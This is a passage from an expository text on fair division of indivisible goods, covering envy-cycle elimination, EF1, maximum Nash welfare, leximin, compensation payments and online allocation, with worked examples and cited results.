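Will gets p because he values it more. Vera now envies him, so she gets q. This makes Will envy her, so he gets r, which brings him to 49 points. He still envies Vera, because q is worth 50 to him, so he also gets s, the only good she values highly. He now has 50 and no longer envies her, so there is no circle of envy to resolve. The total welfare is 51, but it could have been 197.

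Alternatively, we can fix who receives the next good and let that agent choose her favourite remaining good. The worst-case factor is then $n^2-n+1$, which is only slightly better than $n^2$. For 100 agents, it is 9,901 instead of 10,000. For two agents, it is 3. Suppose Vera chooses first and values two goods at 50 each, while Will values them at 100 and 0. If Vera takes the good Will wants, the total welfare is 50 instead of 150.

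Choosing the good and the agent together makes a much bigger difference, even if we do it only once. If the first good goes to the agent who values it most, chosen so that this value is the highest of any agent for any good, and all later choices are arbitrary, the worst-case factor is 8/3 for two agents. For $n \ge 3$ agents it is less than $n+\sqrt{n/2}$, a bound of about 107 when there are 100 agents.

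Why does one choice matter so much? Let $v$ be the highest value that any agent has for a single good, and $T$ the total at the end. In each bundle that somebody envies, set aside the last good that went into it. There are at most $n-1$ such goods, because at least one agent has a bundle that nobody envies. Each agent values her own bundle at least as much as any other bundle without its set-aside good. So all the goods that we didn't set aside are worth at most $n$ times her own bundle to her. In any allocation, the set-aside goods contribute at most $v$ each and the others contribute at most $nT$, so

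$$\text{greatest total}\ \le\ (n-1)\,v+nT.$$

The problem is that $v$ may be far larger than $T$. Vera, for example, values s at 98, but the final total is 51. If the first choice gives someone a good worth $v$ to her, she never has less than that afterwards, so $T$ is at least $v$ and the greatest total is at most $(2n-1)T$. In the example, Vera would get s first, and the total would be at least 98. Celine and Suksompong tighten this argument to get the exact factors.

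Making the greedy choice in every round barely improves the worst case, which is still at least $n$. The bad examples are like the one in which Vera and Will both pick from Vera's ten books. When all agents rank the goods alike but like different numbers of them, the procedure spreads the goods evenly instead of letting the agents who like few goods go first.

For Ann and Ben, the fully greedy version goes as follows:

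- The highest value is 33, so Ben gets a candlestick. Ann now envies him.
- Only Ann can receive the next good, and she takes a candlestick, worth 30 to her. Neither now envies the other.
- The highest remaining value is Ben's 33 for the last candlestick, so he gets it and Ann envies him again.
- Ann gets the armchair.

The total is 40 + 66 = 106, the best EF1 total. Without the envy condition, Ben would have won all three candlesticks.

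With two agents, this version also gives the worse-off agent at least a third of the best minimum any allocation could achieve. With three or more, the worst-off agent may get nothing she values. Suppose Hal and Jo each value three goods at 67, 33 and 0, and Ida values them at 0, 67 and 33. The rule may give the first good to Hal and the second to Ida, leaving Jo with the third, which she values at 0. Giving the second good to Jo and the third to Ida would have given everyone at least 33.

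Celine and Suksompong also tested six versions of the procedure in simulations with two or three agents and up to nine goods. For each combination of number of agents and number of goods, they generated 10,000 cases by drawing every value at random between 0 and 1 and then normalising. They compared the total welfare under each version with the greatest possible total. The version that chooses the good and the agent together each round had the smallest average loss for every combination.

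Otherwise, the average results differed from the worst cases. Choosing only the agent greedily did much better on average than making no greedy choice, although its worst case is no better. Making only the first choice greedily helped much less on average, because one good choice adds little when many goods remain.

The results were similar with two other random distributions and with 3,619 real cases from the Spliddit website. More than half of the real cases had three people and six goods, and some other combinations were rare. Only six cases had two people and nine goods. The simulations are weak evidence about large estates, since none had more than nine goods.

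No way of making the choices always finds the best EF1 allocation. Celine and Suksompong prove this with an example like this one:

| | a | b | c | d | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 33 | 0 | 34 | 33 | 100 |
| Ida | 0 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 100 |
| Jo | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The ordinary greedy rule gives a to Hal, b to Ida, and c and d to Jo, for a total of 166. This is the only optimal allocation, and it is EF1, because Hal and Ida each value Jo's bundle at 33 once they ignore the good they like most in it.

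Envy-cycle elimination can't produce this allocation. If d went into the bundle after c, then just before that nobody envied the agent who held only c. Hal must then have had at least 34 points, but he ends with 33, and no agent's value ever falls during the procedure. If c went in last, the same argument applies to Ida and d. The fully greedy version reaches 150 here, so an executor should run the plain greedy rule and test the result for EF1 before turning to this procedure.

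## Maximising the product of values instead of the sum

Round-robin and envy-cycle elimination guarantee EF1, but the heirs may still find a trade that makes some of them better off and nobody worse off. Using computer simulation, Caragiannis and colleagues found an example where even the EF1 allocation with the greatest total allows such a trade.

When values are additive, one rule always gives an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. It maximises Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values for their own bundles:

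$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i(A_i).$$

The mathematician John Nash studied this product in his theory of bargaining. The sixteen ways to divide Ann and Ben's four goods give eight different pairs of values:

| Ann's goods | Ann's value | Ben's value | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (greedy rule) | 10 | 99 | 109 | 990 |
| a and one candlestick | 40 | 66 | 106 | 2,640 |
| a and two candlesticks | 70 | 33 | 103 | 2,310 |
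| All four goods | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One candlestick | 30 | 67 | 97 | 2,010 |
| Two candlesticks | 60 | 34 | 94 | 2,040 |
| Three candlesticks | 90 | 1 | 91 | 90 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Giving Ann a and b and Ben c and d yields the greatest product, 2,640. This allocation also has the highest total welfare of any EF1 allocation.

Each candlestick that moves from Ben to Ann lowers the sum of their values by 3, however much either of them already has. Whether the product rises or falls depends instead on the percentage change in each person's value. The first candlestick multiplies Ann's value by 4 and Ben's by 2/3, so the product rises. The second multiplies Ann's value by 1.75 and Ben's by 1/2, so the product falls.

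The units of value don't matter either. If Ben stated his values in cents instead of dollars, every product would be 100 times larger, so the same allocation would still have the greatest product. When one agent values each of ten goods at 1 and another values each at a billion, the product is greatest when each agent gets five.

If every allocation leaves some agent with no value, every product is zero. The rule then maximises the product within the largest group of agents who can all receive something they value, and gives the other agents nothing.

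### Why the allocation is EF1

The allocation with the greatest product is Pareto optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is also EF1 by showing that if an agent's envy violated EF1, moving one good to her from the bundle she envies would raise the product.

Suppose agent $i$ still envies agent $j$ after ignoring any one good in $j$'s bundle. Among the goods in that bundle that $i$ values above zero, let $g$ be the one that costs $j$ least for each point that $i$ would gain. Two inequalities hold:

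- $\dfrac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)}\le\dfrac{v_j(A_j)}{v_i(A_j)}$, because the cheapest good costs $j$ no more per point than the bundle as a whole.
- $v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)<v_i(A_j)$, because $i$ is still envious when she ignores $g$.

Multiplying them and rearranging gives

$$\big(v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)\big)\big(v_j(A_j)-v_j(g)\big)>v_i(A_i)\,v_j(A_j).$$

So moving $g$ from $j$ to $i$ raises the product, which is impossible if the product was already at its maximum. This covers the case where everyone has something. An agent outside the group can't fail the test either. If she did, she could take a good she values from someone who would still have another good of value, and the group would be larger.

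The proof uses only moves of a single good, so an executor can start from any allocation that gives everyone something and keep moving goods one at a time as long as each move raises the product. When no such move remains, the allocation is EF1, although it may not be Pareto optimal. For Ann and Ben, one move from the greedy allocation is enough.

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the rule guarantees each of $n$ agents at least $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ of her maximin share, which is half for three agents. The rule cannot guarantee more than this. In more than 95% of 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, it gave everyone the full share, and nobody in any case got less than three quarters of it. Spliddit adopted the rule in May 2016. In the case from the brother's email, it gives two of the three people two goods each and the third person one.

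The product has an older justification when goods can be split. Suppose each person receives an imaginary dollar, and prices adjust until everyone buys her favourite affordable bundle and everything is sold. Nobody envies anyone, because each could have afforded any other bundle. The resulting allocations are exactly those with the greatest product. Computing such an allocation for the flat and then giving each split good to one of the people sharing it is not a reliable way to achieve EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues found a case in which every way of assigning the split goods fails EF1.

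With submodular values, the allocation with the greatest product can fail EF1, but it satisfies a weaker condition: Ann's bundle must be worth at least as much to her as the value that Ben's bundle, minus one good, would add to it. Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that EF1 and Pareto optimality can conflict for such values, so no rule can always guarantee both.

### Why other functions fail

Additive welfarist rules maximise the sum of a function of each agent's value, such as its square root. Suksompong proved that the only such rules that guarantee EF1 are those equivalent to maximising the product. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extends this result to rules that maximise any continuous function of the agents' values that rises whenever one agent's value does.

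The proof uses cases like this one. Lena values each of two goods at 10, and Milo values each at 30. A third good is worth 9.99 to Lena and nothing to Milo. If Milo got both of the first two goods, Lena would have at most 9.99 and would value his bundle at 10 or more even with one good removed. If Lena got both, Milo would have nothing he values. EF1 therefore requires them to take one each, and the third good goes to Lena because she values it and Milo does not.

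So the function must score (19.99, 30) at least as high as (9.99, 60), the values if Milo took both goods. The sum fails this condition because 49.99 is less than 69.99. If 9.99 is replaced by values approaching 10, continuity implies that (20, 30) must score at least as high as (10, 60). If the third good is worth nearly 30 to Milo and nothing to Lena, then by the same argument (10, 60) must score at least as high as (20, 30), so the two pairs must have equal scores.

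Doubling one agent's value and halving the other's must not change the score. Cases with more goods show the same for factors of 3/2, 4/3 and so on, and combining these factors gives every ratio of whole numbers. By continuity, the score can depend only on the product.

This argument fails if more than one good may be ignored, because Lena's case depends on a hundredth of a point. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine and colleagues, October 2026) closes this gap by proving that only the product guarantees EFk. The result also holds for the weaker PROPk, and even when each agent values all the goods equally.

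Suppose Lena values each of 2,000 identical goods at 0.01 and Milo values each at 0.03. PROP5 requires each to get at least 995 goods, so the total values of their shares must be very close to 10 and 30. With more and smaller goods, these totals can be made as close to 10 and 30 as we like. The function must therefore score (10, 30) at least as high as any other division of the goods, such as (10.1, 29.7), which gives Lena 1% more and Milo 1% less.

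The same holds from any starting point, so a small percentage gain for one agent and an equal percentage loss for the other can never raise the score. Many such tiny steps lead from (10, 30) to (20, 15), and the product hardly changes along the way. The score can't rise in either direction along this path, so it must be the same at both ends, which means it again depends only on the product.

This example depends on the difference in units. If we normalised the values, Lena and Milo would have identical values, and a rule based on any strictly concave function, such as the square root, would split the goods evenly. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine and colleagues attribute the product's advantage to its scale invariance. But they also prove that with three or more agents, the product is the only one of Suksompong's rules that guarantees EF1 even when values are normalised.

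### Two agents with normalised values

With two agents there is more choice. Eckart and colleagues study a family of averages called $p$-means. If $s_i$ is the share of her total value that agent $i$ receives, the normalised $p$-mean is

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ the $p$-mean is the ordinary average, so maximising it maximises the normalised total. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest share.

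Suppose Ruth values a piano at 45 and each of ten books at 5.5, while Saul values the piano at 30 and each book at 7. Ruth gets the piano under all the rules below, but they give her different numbers of books:

| Ruth's books | Ruth's value | Saul's value | Total ($p=1$) | Sum of square roots ($p=1/2$) | Product ($p=0$) | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 70 | **115** | **15.07** | 3,150 | 45 |
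| 1 | 50.5 | 63 | 113.5 | 15.04 | **3,181.5** | 50.5 |
| 2 | 56 | 56 | 112 | 14.97 | 3,136 | **56** |

Ruth gets no books and values Saul's bundle at 49.5 even after one book is removed, so the allocation fails EF1. The square root favours equality more than the sum does, but not enough to guarantee EF1.

Eckart and colleagues prove that for two agents, maximising any normalised $p$-mean with $p\le0$ gives an allocation that is EF1 and Pareto optimal, while for every $p>0$ the allocation can fail even PROP1. The proof for $p\le0$ uses the fact that if one pair of numbers has a larger product than another and at least as large a minimum, it also has a larger $p$-mean for every such $p$.

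So it is enough to show that any allocation failing EF1 can be improved in both respects. Suppose Ruth fails the test, and take a book whose move to her would raise the product. Ruth has less than half of her total value. Saul has more than half of his, since otherwise swapping the bundles would help her without hurting him. There are two cases:

- If Saul would still have at least as many points as Ruth had before, move the book. The lower value doesn't fall, and the product rises.
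- Otherwise, move the book and then swap the two bundles. Ruth gets Saul's old bundle without the book, which she preferred to her own. Saul gets everything else, which is worth more than half of his total to him.

With three or more agents, the rules with negative $p$ fail. Suppose Hal values seven goods equally, at about 14.3 each. Ida values six of them at 0.1 each and the seventh at 99.4, and Jo values only the seventh. Jo must get the seventh good, or she would have nothing. At $p=-1$, Ida then gets five of the other six because their total value to her is so small, and Hal gets one. Adding another good would bring him only to 28.6, below his proportional share of 33⅓. Maximising the product gives Hal and Ida three each.

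### Raising the lowest value first

The leximin rule maximises the lowest value, then the second lowest, and so on. For Ann and Ben it chooses the same allocation as the product, and it gives Ruth two books. If two of three people want only the same ring, one of them must get nothing, so the lowest value is zero in every allocation. Without the later steps, the rule could then give the third person's goods to people who don't want them.

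Leximin depends on units, as the ten-goods case showed. For two agents with normalised values, it always gives an EFX allocation, according to a result by Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden that Eckart and colleagues cite. With more agents, neither leximin nor maximising the product can guarantee EFX, because both always choose Pareto optimal allocations. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives a case with four agents and eight goods, each worth something to every agent, in which no Pareto optimal allocation is EFX.

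### Whole-number values and the cost of avoiding zero

Another exception applies when all values are whole numbers, as on Spliddit. The harmonic rule scores an agent with $x$ points at

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1x$$

and maximises the sum of the scores. Luisa Montanari and three co-authors proved in 2025 that it guarantees EF1 for whole-number values. The score grows almost like a logarithm, and maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product. With whole numbers, an agent who fails the test falls short by at least one full point, which is enough to cover the difference between the two.

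The harmonic score for no points is 0, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the product rule gives up almost any amount of value to keep one more person above zero. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine and colleagues illustrate this with $n$ people and $n$ goods. When $n = 10$, the first person values good 1 at 10 and the other goods at 0. Each later person values the good with her own number at 1 and the preceding good at 9.

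Everyone can get something only if each person receives the good with her own number. The first person must get good 1, so the second must get good 2, the third good 3, and so on. The product rule chooses this allocation, whose values sum to $10+9\times1=19$.

The greedy rule gives good 1 to the first person, goods 2 to 9 to people 3 to 10, one each, and good 10 to the tenth. The total is 83. The second person gets nothing instead of 1 point, but seven people have 9 points instead of 1, and the tenth has 10. The allocation is EF1, because no one holds more than one good that the second person values. The harmonic rule chooses the same allocation.

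For $n$ people the totals are $2n-1$ and $n^2-2n+3$, so the loss approaches a factor of $n/2$. The second person might still object to getting nothing. But she could get at most a tenth of her total value without leaving someone else with nothing, and the others would lose a lot of value as a result.

Bei and colleagues prove that for normalised values, the product rule reduces total welfare by at most a factor of order $n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. For two agents the worst-case factor is between 27/23 and 5/4, so the rule always achieves at least 80% of the greatest total. Under leximin the worst-case factor for two agents is 3/2, so they may get only two thirds of the greatest total.

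### Computing the greatest product

If two heirs value the goods identically, the product is greatest when they split the total value as evenly as possible. Finding that split is the Partition problem again, so maximising the product is NP-hard even for two people. Computers can often still solve the problem in practice. The method that Caragiannis and colleagues built for Spliddit solved cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

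For larger problems, fast methods can approximate the greatest geometric mean. From 2018 the best guarantee was a factor of $e^{1/e}$, or about 69.2% of the maximum. Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm*, was the first to improve on this. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports Viswanathan's own estimate that the gain is about $10^{-80}$. No fast method can guarantee more than about 93.5% of the maximum unless P = NP.

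Viswanathan first lets people hold fractions of goods, then assigns each good to one person at random, with probabilities based on those fractions. The old guarantee is tight only for people whose shares have a special form: a few very valuable goods whose fractions add up to $1-1/e$, and many goods worth much less. If few people have such shares, the old method already does better than its guarantee. If most do, the new method hands out the valuable goods first, then moves less valuable goods from people who received a valuable one to people who did not.

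These results matter more to theorists than to executors because, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out, an allocation whose product is close to the maximum may have none of the rule's fairness properties.

### Reweighting the greedy rule

An executor can also get EF1 and Pareto optimality without maximising the product. Fractional Pareto optimality, a stronger condition, requires that nobody could gain without someone else losing even if goods could be split. With additive values, an allocation meets this condition exactly when it maximises the weighted sum of the agents' values for some choice of positive weights, one for each agent. The greedy rule would produce the same allocation from the weighted values, with ties broken suitably.

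For Ann and Ben, multiplying Ann's values by 1.1 gives 11, 33, 33 and 33. Her value for the armchair is then higher than Ben's, and her value for each candlestick equals his. Giving her the armchair and one candlestick therefore maximises the total of the scaled values and is also EF1.

Such weights always exist. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (2026) credits the proof to Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, who showed that with additive values, an allocation that is both EF1 and fractionally Pareto optimal always exists. They also gave a method for finding an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation, but its running time grows with the size of the values. For a fixed number of agents, there is a method that is fast however large the values are. Whether a fast method exists for any number of agents was still an open question in 2025.

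Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved the same existence result for chores, which are items people would rather not receive, such as cleaning the flat. For chores, EF1 means that any envy disappears once the envious person drops one of her own chores. The question had been open for years, partly because no known rule does for chores what maximising the product does for goods. Mahara used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable weights exist, and then a step-by-step procedure to choose among the allocations that are optimal for those weights.

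## Paying compensation to those who receive less

The remedies so far change who gets the goods, which can lower total welfare, and most of them still leave some envy. If money is available, we can avoid both problems by keeping the greedy rule's allocation and paying the people who envy others until they no longer do.

In *Fair Division with Subsidy*, Halpern and Shah describe a ring that Alice values at $100 and Bob at $150. If Alice gets the ring, Bob needs at least $150 to avoid envying her, but then Alice would rather have his money than the ring. If Bob gets the ring, any payment to Alice from $100 to $150 leaves neither envious.

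This assumes that people can state their values in money, that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else she has, and that someone has the money to pay. The Winsor grandchildren, who found paying each other distasteful, would have rejected the method.

Money gives everyone a common unit, so we no longer normalise valuations. Rescaling them would break the link with dollars. But the unit measures only what people would pay, and a rich heir may put a higher price on a candlestick than a poor heir who would enjoy it more.

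Payments work best in the cases where the greedy rule is least fair. If one agent values each of ten goods at $1 and another values each at $1 billion, the total is greatest when the second agent gets all ten. Paying the first agent $10 then removes her envy and keeps that total, whereas EF1 requires giving each agent five goods, which loses almost half of it.

### When payments can remove all envy

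Write $p_i$ for the payment to agent $i$. An allocation with payments is envy-free if, for every pair of agents,

$$v_i(A_i)+p_i\ \ge\ v_i(A_j)+p_j.$$

Halpern and Shah prove that payments can remove all envy from an allocation exactly when reassigning its bundles among the recipients, without splitting any bundle, cannot raise total welfare.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the payments work, and rearrange the inequality to

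$$v_i(A_j)-v_i(A_i)\ \le\ p_i-p_j.$$

The left side is the value agent $i$ would gain by taking $j$'s bundle. If we reassign the bundles among the agents and add up the corresponding inequalities, each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right side is zero. Reassigning the bundles therefore can't raise total welfare.

Every allocation with the greatest total welfare meets the condition, because reassigning its bundles cannot raise the total. The greedy rule produces such an allocation when values are additive, so payments can always remove any envy it leaves.

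With two agents, the only reassignment is a swap. If the points in the Ann and Ben example are dollars, these are the allocations that payments can repair:

| Ann's goods | Total | Total after a swap | Smallest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (greedy rule) | 109 | 91 | $80 to Ann |
| a and one candlestick | 106 | 94 | $20 to Ann |
| a and two candlesticks | 103 | 97 | $34 to Ben |
| All four goods | 100 | 100 | $100 to Ben |

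Giving Ben everything and paying Ann $100 also prevents envy. In each of the other allocations, the total value would rise if Ann and Ben swapped bundles, so no payment can prevent envy. For example, if Ann has only one candlestick, she needs $40 to stop envying Ben. But Ben would then value her candlestick and money at $73, more than the $67 at which he values his own goods.

### Working out the smallest payments

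To calculate the payments, we draw an arrow from every agent to every other agent and label it with the first agent's envy of the second:

$$w(i,j)=v_i(A_j)-v_i(A_i).$$

The label is negative if $i$ prefers her own bundle. The smallest payment to each agent is the largest sum of labels along any path of arrows that starts at her, where a path with no arrows has sum zero.

She can't be paid less, because for each arrow from $i$ to $j$ on the path, $p_i-p_j$ must be at least the arrow's label. Adding these inequalities along the path shows that her payment must exceed the last agent's by at least the sum of the labels, and the last agent's payment isn't negative. These payments are also enough, because one path from $i$ goes to $j$ and then follows $j$'s best path. So $p_i$ is at least $w(i,j)+p_j$, which means $i$ doesn't envy $j$. The calculation would fail only if some cycle of arrows had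 a positive sum, and the agents on it could then raise the total by passing their bundles along the cycle.

After the greedy allocation, the arrow from Ann to Ben has the label 90 − 10 = 80, and the arrow from Ben to Ann has 1 − 99 = −98. Ann needs $80 and Ben needs nothing. Ben still doesn't envy her, because he values his candlesticks at $99 and her armchair and money together at $81.

Under the EF1 allocation with a total value of 106, the labels are 20 and −32, so Ann needs only $20. Giving up $3 of total value cuts the payment by $60.

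With three or more agents, one payment can make another necessary. Suppose Ida has a lamp, Jo has two vases and Hal has nothing. Ida would pay $100 for each of the three goods, Jo would pay $100 for each vase and nothing for the lamp, and Hal would pay $100 for the lamp and nothing for a vase. Ida needs $100 to stop envying Jo. Hal then envies Ida for both the lamp and the money, so he needs $200, although he doesn't want anything Jo has.

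Payments can also reward exaggeration. If Ann says each candlestick is worth $32 to her instead of $30, Ben still wins all three, but her payment rises from $80 to $86. She risks getting candlesticks instead of compensation if her figure goes above Ben's $33.

### When the heirs pay each other

The participants can fund the compensation themselves. Halpern and Shah subtract the average payment from everyone's payment, which makes the payments sum to zero and leaves all the comparisons between participants unchanged. They show that this also minimizes the largest amount anyone has to pay.

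The average for Ann and Ben is $40, so Ben pays Ann $40. Ann then has $50 in goods and money, and Ben has $59. Under the EF1 allocation with a total of 106, Ben pays $10, leaving Ann with $50 and Ben with $56. The greedy allocation's extra $3 therefore all goes to Ben. If he paid Ann $41 instead, both would be better off than under the EF1 allocation with its $10 payment.

Ann ends with half of her total value, which illustrates a general result. Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021) show in *Two Birds With One Stone* that when payments sum to zero and nobody is envious, every agent has at least her proportional share. The argument is the same as without money, since the payments cancel out when an agent averages over all the bundles.

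The heirs may not have enough cash to pay compensation. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) limits what each agent can pay. In an example like the paper's, Hal and Jo each value a piano at $400 and each of two vases at $100, while Ida values the piano at $600 and each vase at $200. Hal has $200 to spend, and the others have nothing. The greedy rule gives everything to Ida, who can't compensate anyone. Nobody is envious if Hal gets the piano and pays Jo $200 while Ida gets the vases, but total welfare falls from $1,000 to $800.

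If each of $n$ agents can pay up to a fraction $1-1/n$ of her value for her favourite good, payments between the agents can always make some allocation envy-free. For Ann and Ben, these limits are $15 and $16.50, which are enough for the EF1 allocation with a total of 106 but not for the greedy one. Slightly lower limits can make envy unavoidable. If four heirs each value a ring at $300 and can pay at most $200, rather than the $225 this fraction gives, whoever gets the ring keeps at least $100 of value. The other three then need $100 each, which is more in total than she can pay.

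### How large the payments can get

To compare cases, researchers measure payments in units of the largest value anyone puts on a single good. For Ann and Ben, this unit is $33.

Halpern and Shah prove that if we must keep a given optimal allocation of $m$ goods among $n$ agents, the payments needed total at most $(n-1)m$ units. An agent's envy of a bundle is at most one unit per good in it, and a path that visits each bundle at most once can't pass more than $m$ goods. So nobody needs more than $m$ units, and at least one agent needs nothing. The total reaches this maximum when everyone values every good at one unit and one agent gets them all. The greedy rule can produce this allocation if it breaks every tie in favor of the same agent.

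Far less money is enough if we can choose the allocation. Brustle, Dippel and colleagues (2019) prove in *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* that there is always an EF1 allocation in which paying each agent at most one unit removes the remaining envy. At least one agent needs no payment, so the total is at most $n-1$ units. No smaller total can be guaranteed, because when there is only one good and everyone values it at one unit, each of the $n-1$ agents who don't get it needs one unit.

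For eight heirs and twenty goods, the two bounds are 140 and 7 units. For Ann and Ben, the bounds are $132 and $33, and the actual payments are $80 and $20.

Brustle and colleagues find their allocation in rounds:

1. Give each agent one of the remaining goods, choosing the goods so that the total value handed out in this round is as large as possible.
2. Repeat until no goods remain. Some agents may get nothing in the last round.

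For Ann and Ben, the best first round gives each of them a candlestick, for a total of 63. In the second round, Ann gets the armchair and Ben the last candlestick. This is the EF1 allocation with a total of 106.

As in round-robin, the allocation is always EF1 because no agent prefers a good left over after a round to the one she got in that round. Payments can remove any remaining envy because no reassignment of the bundles raises the total value. Such a reassignment would also raise the value of at least one round, and each round's value is already as high as possible.

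EF1 alone doesn't guarantee payments this small. It limits each agent's envy of any one other agent to one unit, but envy can build up along a path, as it did for Hal. Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*, note that even when an allocation is EF1 and payments can remove its envy, one agent may need a payment of $n-1$ units.

Brustle and colleagues rule this out for their allocation by linking the path's last agent back to its first, which makes a cycle. The cycle's sum can't be positive, so the path's sum is at most the amount by which the last agent prefers her own bundle to the first agent's. That amount may be much more than one unit, so the proof raises the agents' values for each other's goods until nobody prefers her own bundle to another's by more than one unit, and shows that payments can still remove all envy. Raising those values can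 only increase the payments needed, so the limit also holds for the true values.

The guarantees extend to chores, but no one has shown that a single allocation can meet them all. *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of goods and chores always has an EF1 allocation in which payments can remove all envy. Lu and colleagues prove that paying one unit per person is enough to remove envy for such mixtures, though their allocation may not be EF1.

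### Small payments or a large total

Keeping payments small can greatly reduce total value. Brustle's rounds give everyone almost the same number of goods, even if one agent values them all far more than the others do. With many goods, the total can then be close to $1/n$ of the greatest possible total.

Narayan and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable if payments must not grow with the number of goods. In some cases, securing a fraction $\alpha$ of the greatest total requires transfers of at least

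$$\tfrac14\Big(\alpha-\tfrac1n\Big)^2 m$$

units, counting both what agents pay and what they receive. For two agents and three quarters of the greatest total, this is $m/64$ units, or 100 units for 6,400 goods.

The result is different for the product of values. Narayan and colleagues start from an allocation that maximises Nash welfare, reassign its bundles to maximise the total value, and then add transfers to remove envy. The geometric mean of the agents' values after transfers is always at least 69% of the greatest possible without money. With additive values, the transfers total at most $2n^2$ units, however many goods there are.

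Finding the allocation that needs the least money is NP-hard, because an allocation that needs none is envy-free, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. In *Computing envy-freeable allocations with limited subsidies*, Caragiannis and Ioannidis (2020) give a method that comes as close as we like to the smallest payment when the number of agents is fixed. They also show that when the number of agents can grow, even a good approximation is hard to find.

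The smallest payment needed is often far below the worst case. Halpern and Shah calculated it for 3,535 cases from Spliddit and found that 68% needed no money and 93% needed at most one unit in total. Spliddit's users value goods in points rather than money, so these figures are only a rough guide to real payments.

With random values, the payment needed depends on whether the goods divide evenly among the agents. Wu (2026) shows in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* that if $r$ goods are left over after giving everyone the same number, the smallest total payment is close to $n-r$ units when the number of agents $n$ is large. With 100 agents, 200 goods will probably need no payment, while 201 goods could need almost 99 units. These figures are for the best choice of allocation, and the greedy allocation usually needs many more goods before it requires no payment.

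### Payments when goods arrive over time

An executor may have to hand out each good as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. *Online Fair Division With Subsidy* (Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with payments made only at the end. Because the goods may stop arriving at any moment, the allocation after every step must be one in which payments could remove all envy.

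With additive values, the greedy rule always achieves this. Suppose no reassignment of the bundles raises the total, and a new good goes to the agent who values it most. Any reassignment either leaves that good with her or moves it to someone who values it no more than she does, so it still can't raise the total.

The payments can be as large as in the worst case for a given allocation, and no other rule avoids this. Suppose Vera and Will see three goods arrive in this order:

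| | First | Second | Third | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 92 | 94 | 98 | 284 |
| Will | 91 | 92 | 94 | 277 |

Vera must get the first good. She values it $1 more than Will does, the second $2 more and the third $4 more, so each difference is larger than all the earlier ones combined. If Will got a new good while Vera held all the earlier ones, swapping their bundles would raise total welfare. Vera must therefore get every good, and Will needs a payment of $277. If we had known all three goods at the start, we could have given Vera the third and Will the other two, and paid Vera only $88.

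Similar examples with $n$ agents require payments arbitrarily close to $(n-1)m$ units, so the bound of one unit per agent does not hold when goods arrive one at a time.

Kulkarni and colleagues find smaller bounds for some kinds of values. If all agents have identical values, $n-1$ units are still enough. If everyone who wants a good agrees on its value, giving it to whichever of them has the least so far keeps the payments to at most $n(n-1)/2$ units. No rule can guarantee less, even with yes-or-no values. For ten agents, this is 45 units, compared with 9 if all the goods are known in advance. This rule can give Ida the lamp and Jo both vases if a vase arrives first, then the lamp, then the other vase, and the ties go against Hal and Ida. The payments of $200 and $100 to Hal and Ida total three units, the maximum for three agents.

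When values aren't additive, it may be impossible to keep envy removable. Suppose Cal's and Dee's values are additive, except that Cal values no bundle above 90 and Dee values none above 100. Cal values the first good at 90 and Dee at 80, so Cal must get it. Cal values the second good at 90 and Dee at 50. If Cal gets this one too, the total is 90, but swapping their bundles would make it 100. If Dee gets it, the total is 140, but a swap would make it 170. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for submodular values even when each good adds only 0 or 1, and also for goods that are worth more together.

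*Online House Allocation with Subsidy* (Teh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies houses that arrive one at a time, where each person ends up with exactly one. If people can exchange earlier houses, a single chain of moves after each arrival is enough to keep envy removable by payments, though the chain may involve a number of people proportional to $n$. But even with two people and four houses, no rule can guarantee a total payment within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible one.

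## Goods that arrive one at a time

Payments can remove envy even when goods arrive over time, but food banks and similar charities have nothing to pay with. In Indiana, a programme called Food Drop sends truckloads of rejected food to food banks instead of landfill. An employee decides where each load goes, according to *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024). Donated food often spoils quickly, so whoever allocates it usually can't wait to see what arrives next.

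Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues modeled the food bank's problem mathematically in *Online Fair Division* (2015). In their model, goods arrive one at a time. When a good arrives, the agents' values for it become known, and it must go to one agent immediately and permanently.

With additive values, the greedy rule allocates each good separately, so it doesn't require information about later goods. But fairness depends on whole bundles, including goods that haven't arrived yet. The coordinator also can't normalise the values, since that requires knowing each agent's value for every good in advance.

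### An early choice that nobody can undo

Suppose three goods arrive for Ann and Ben in this order:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 30 |

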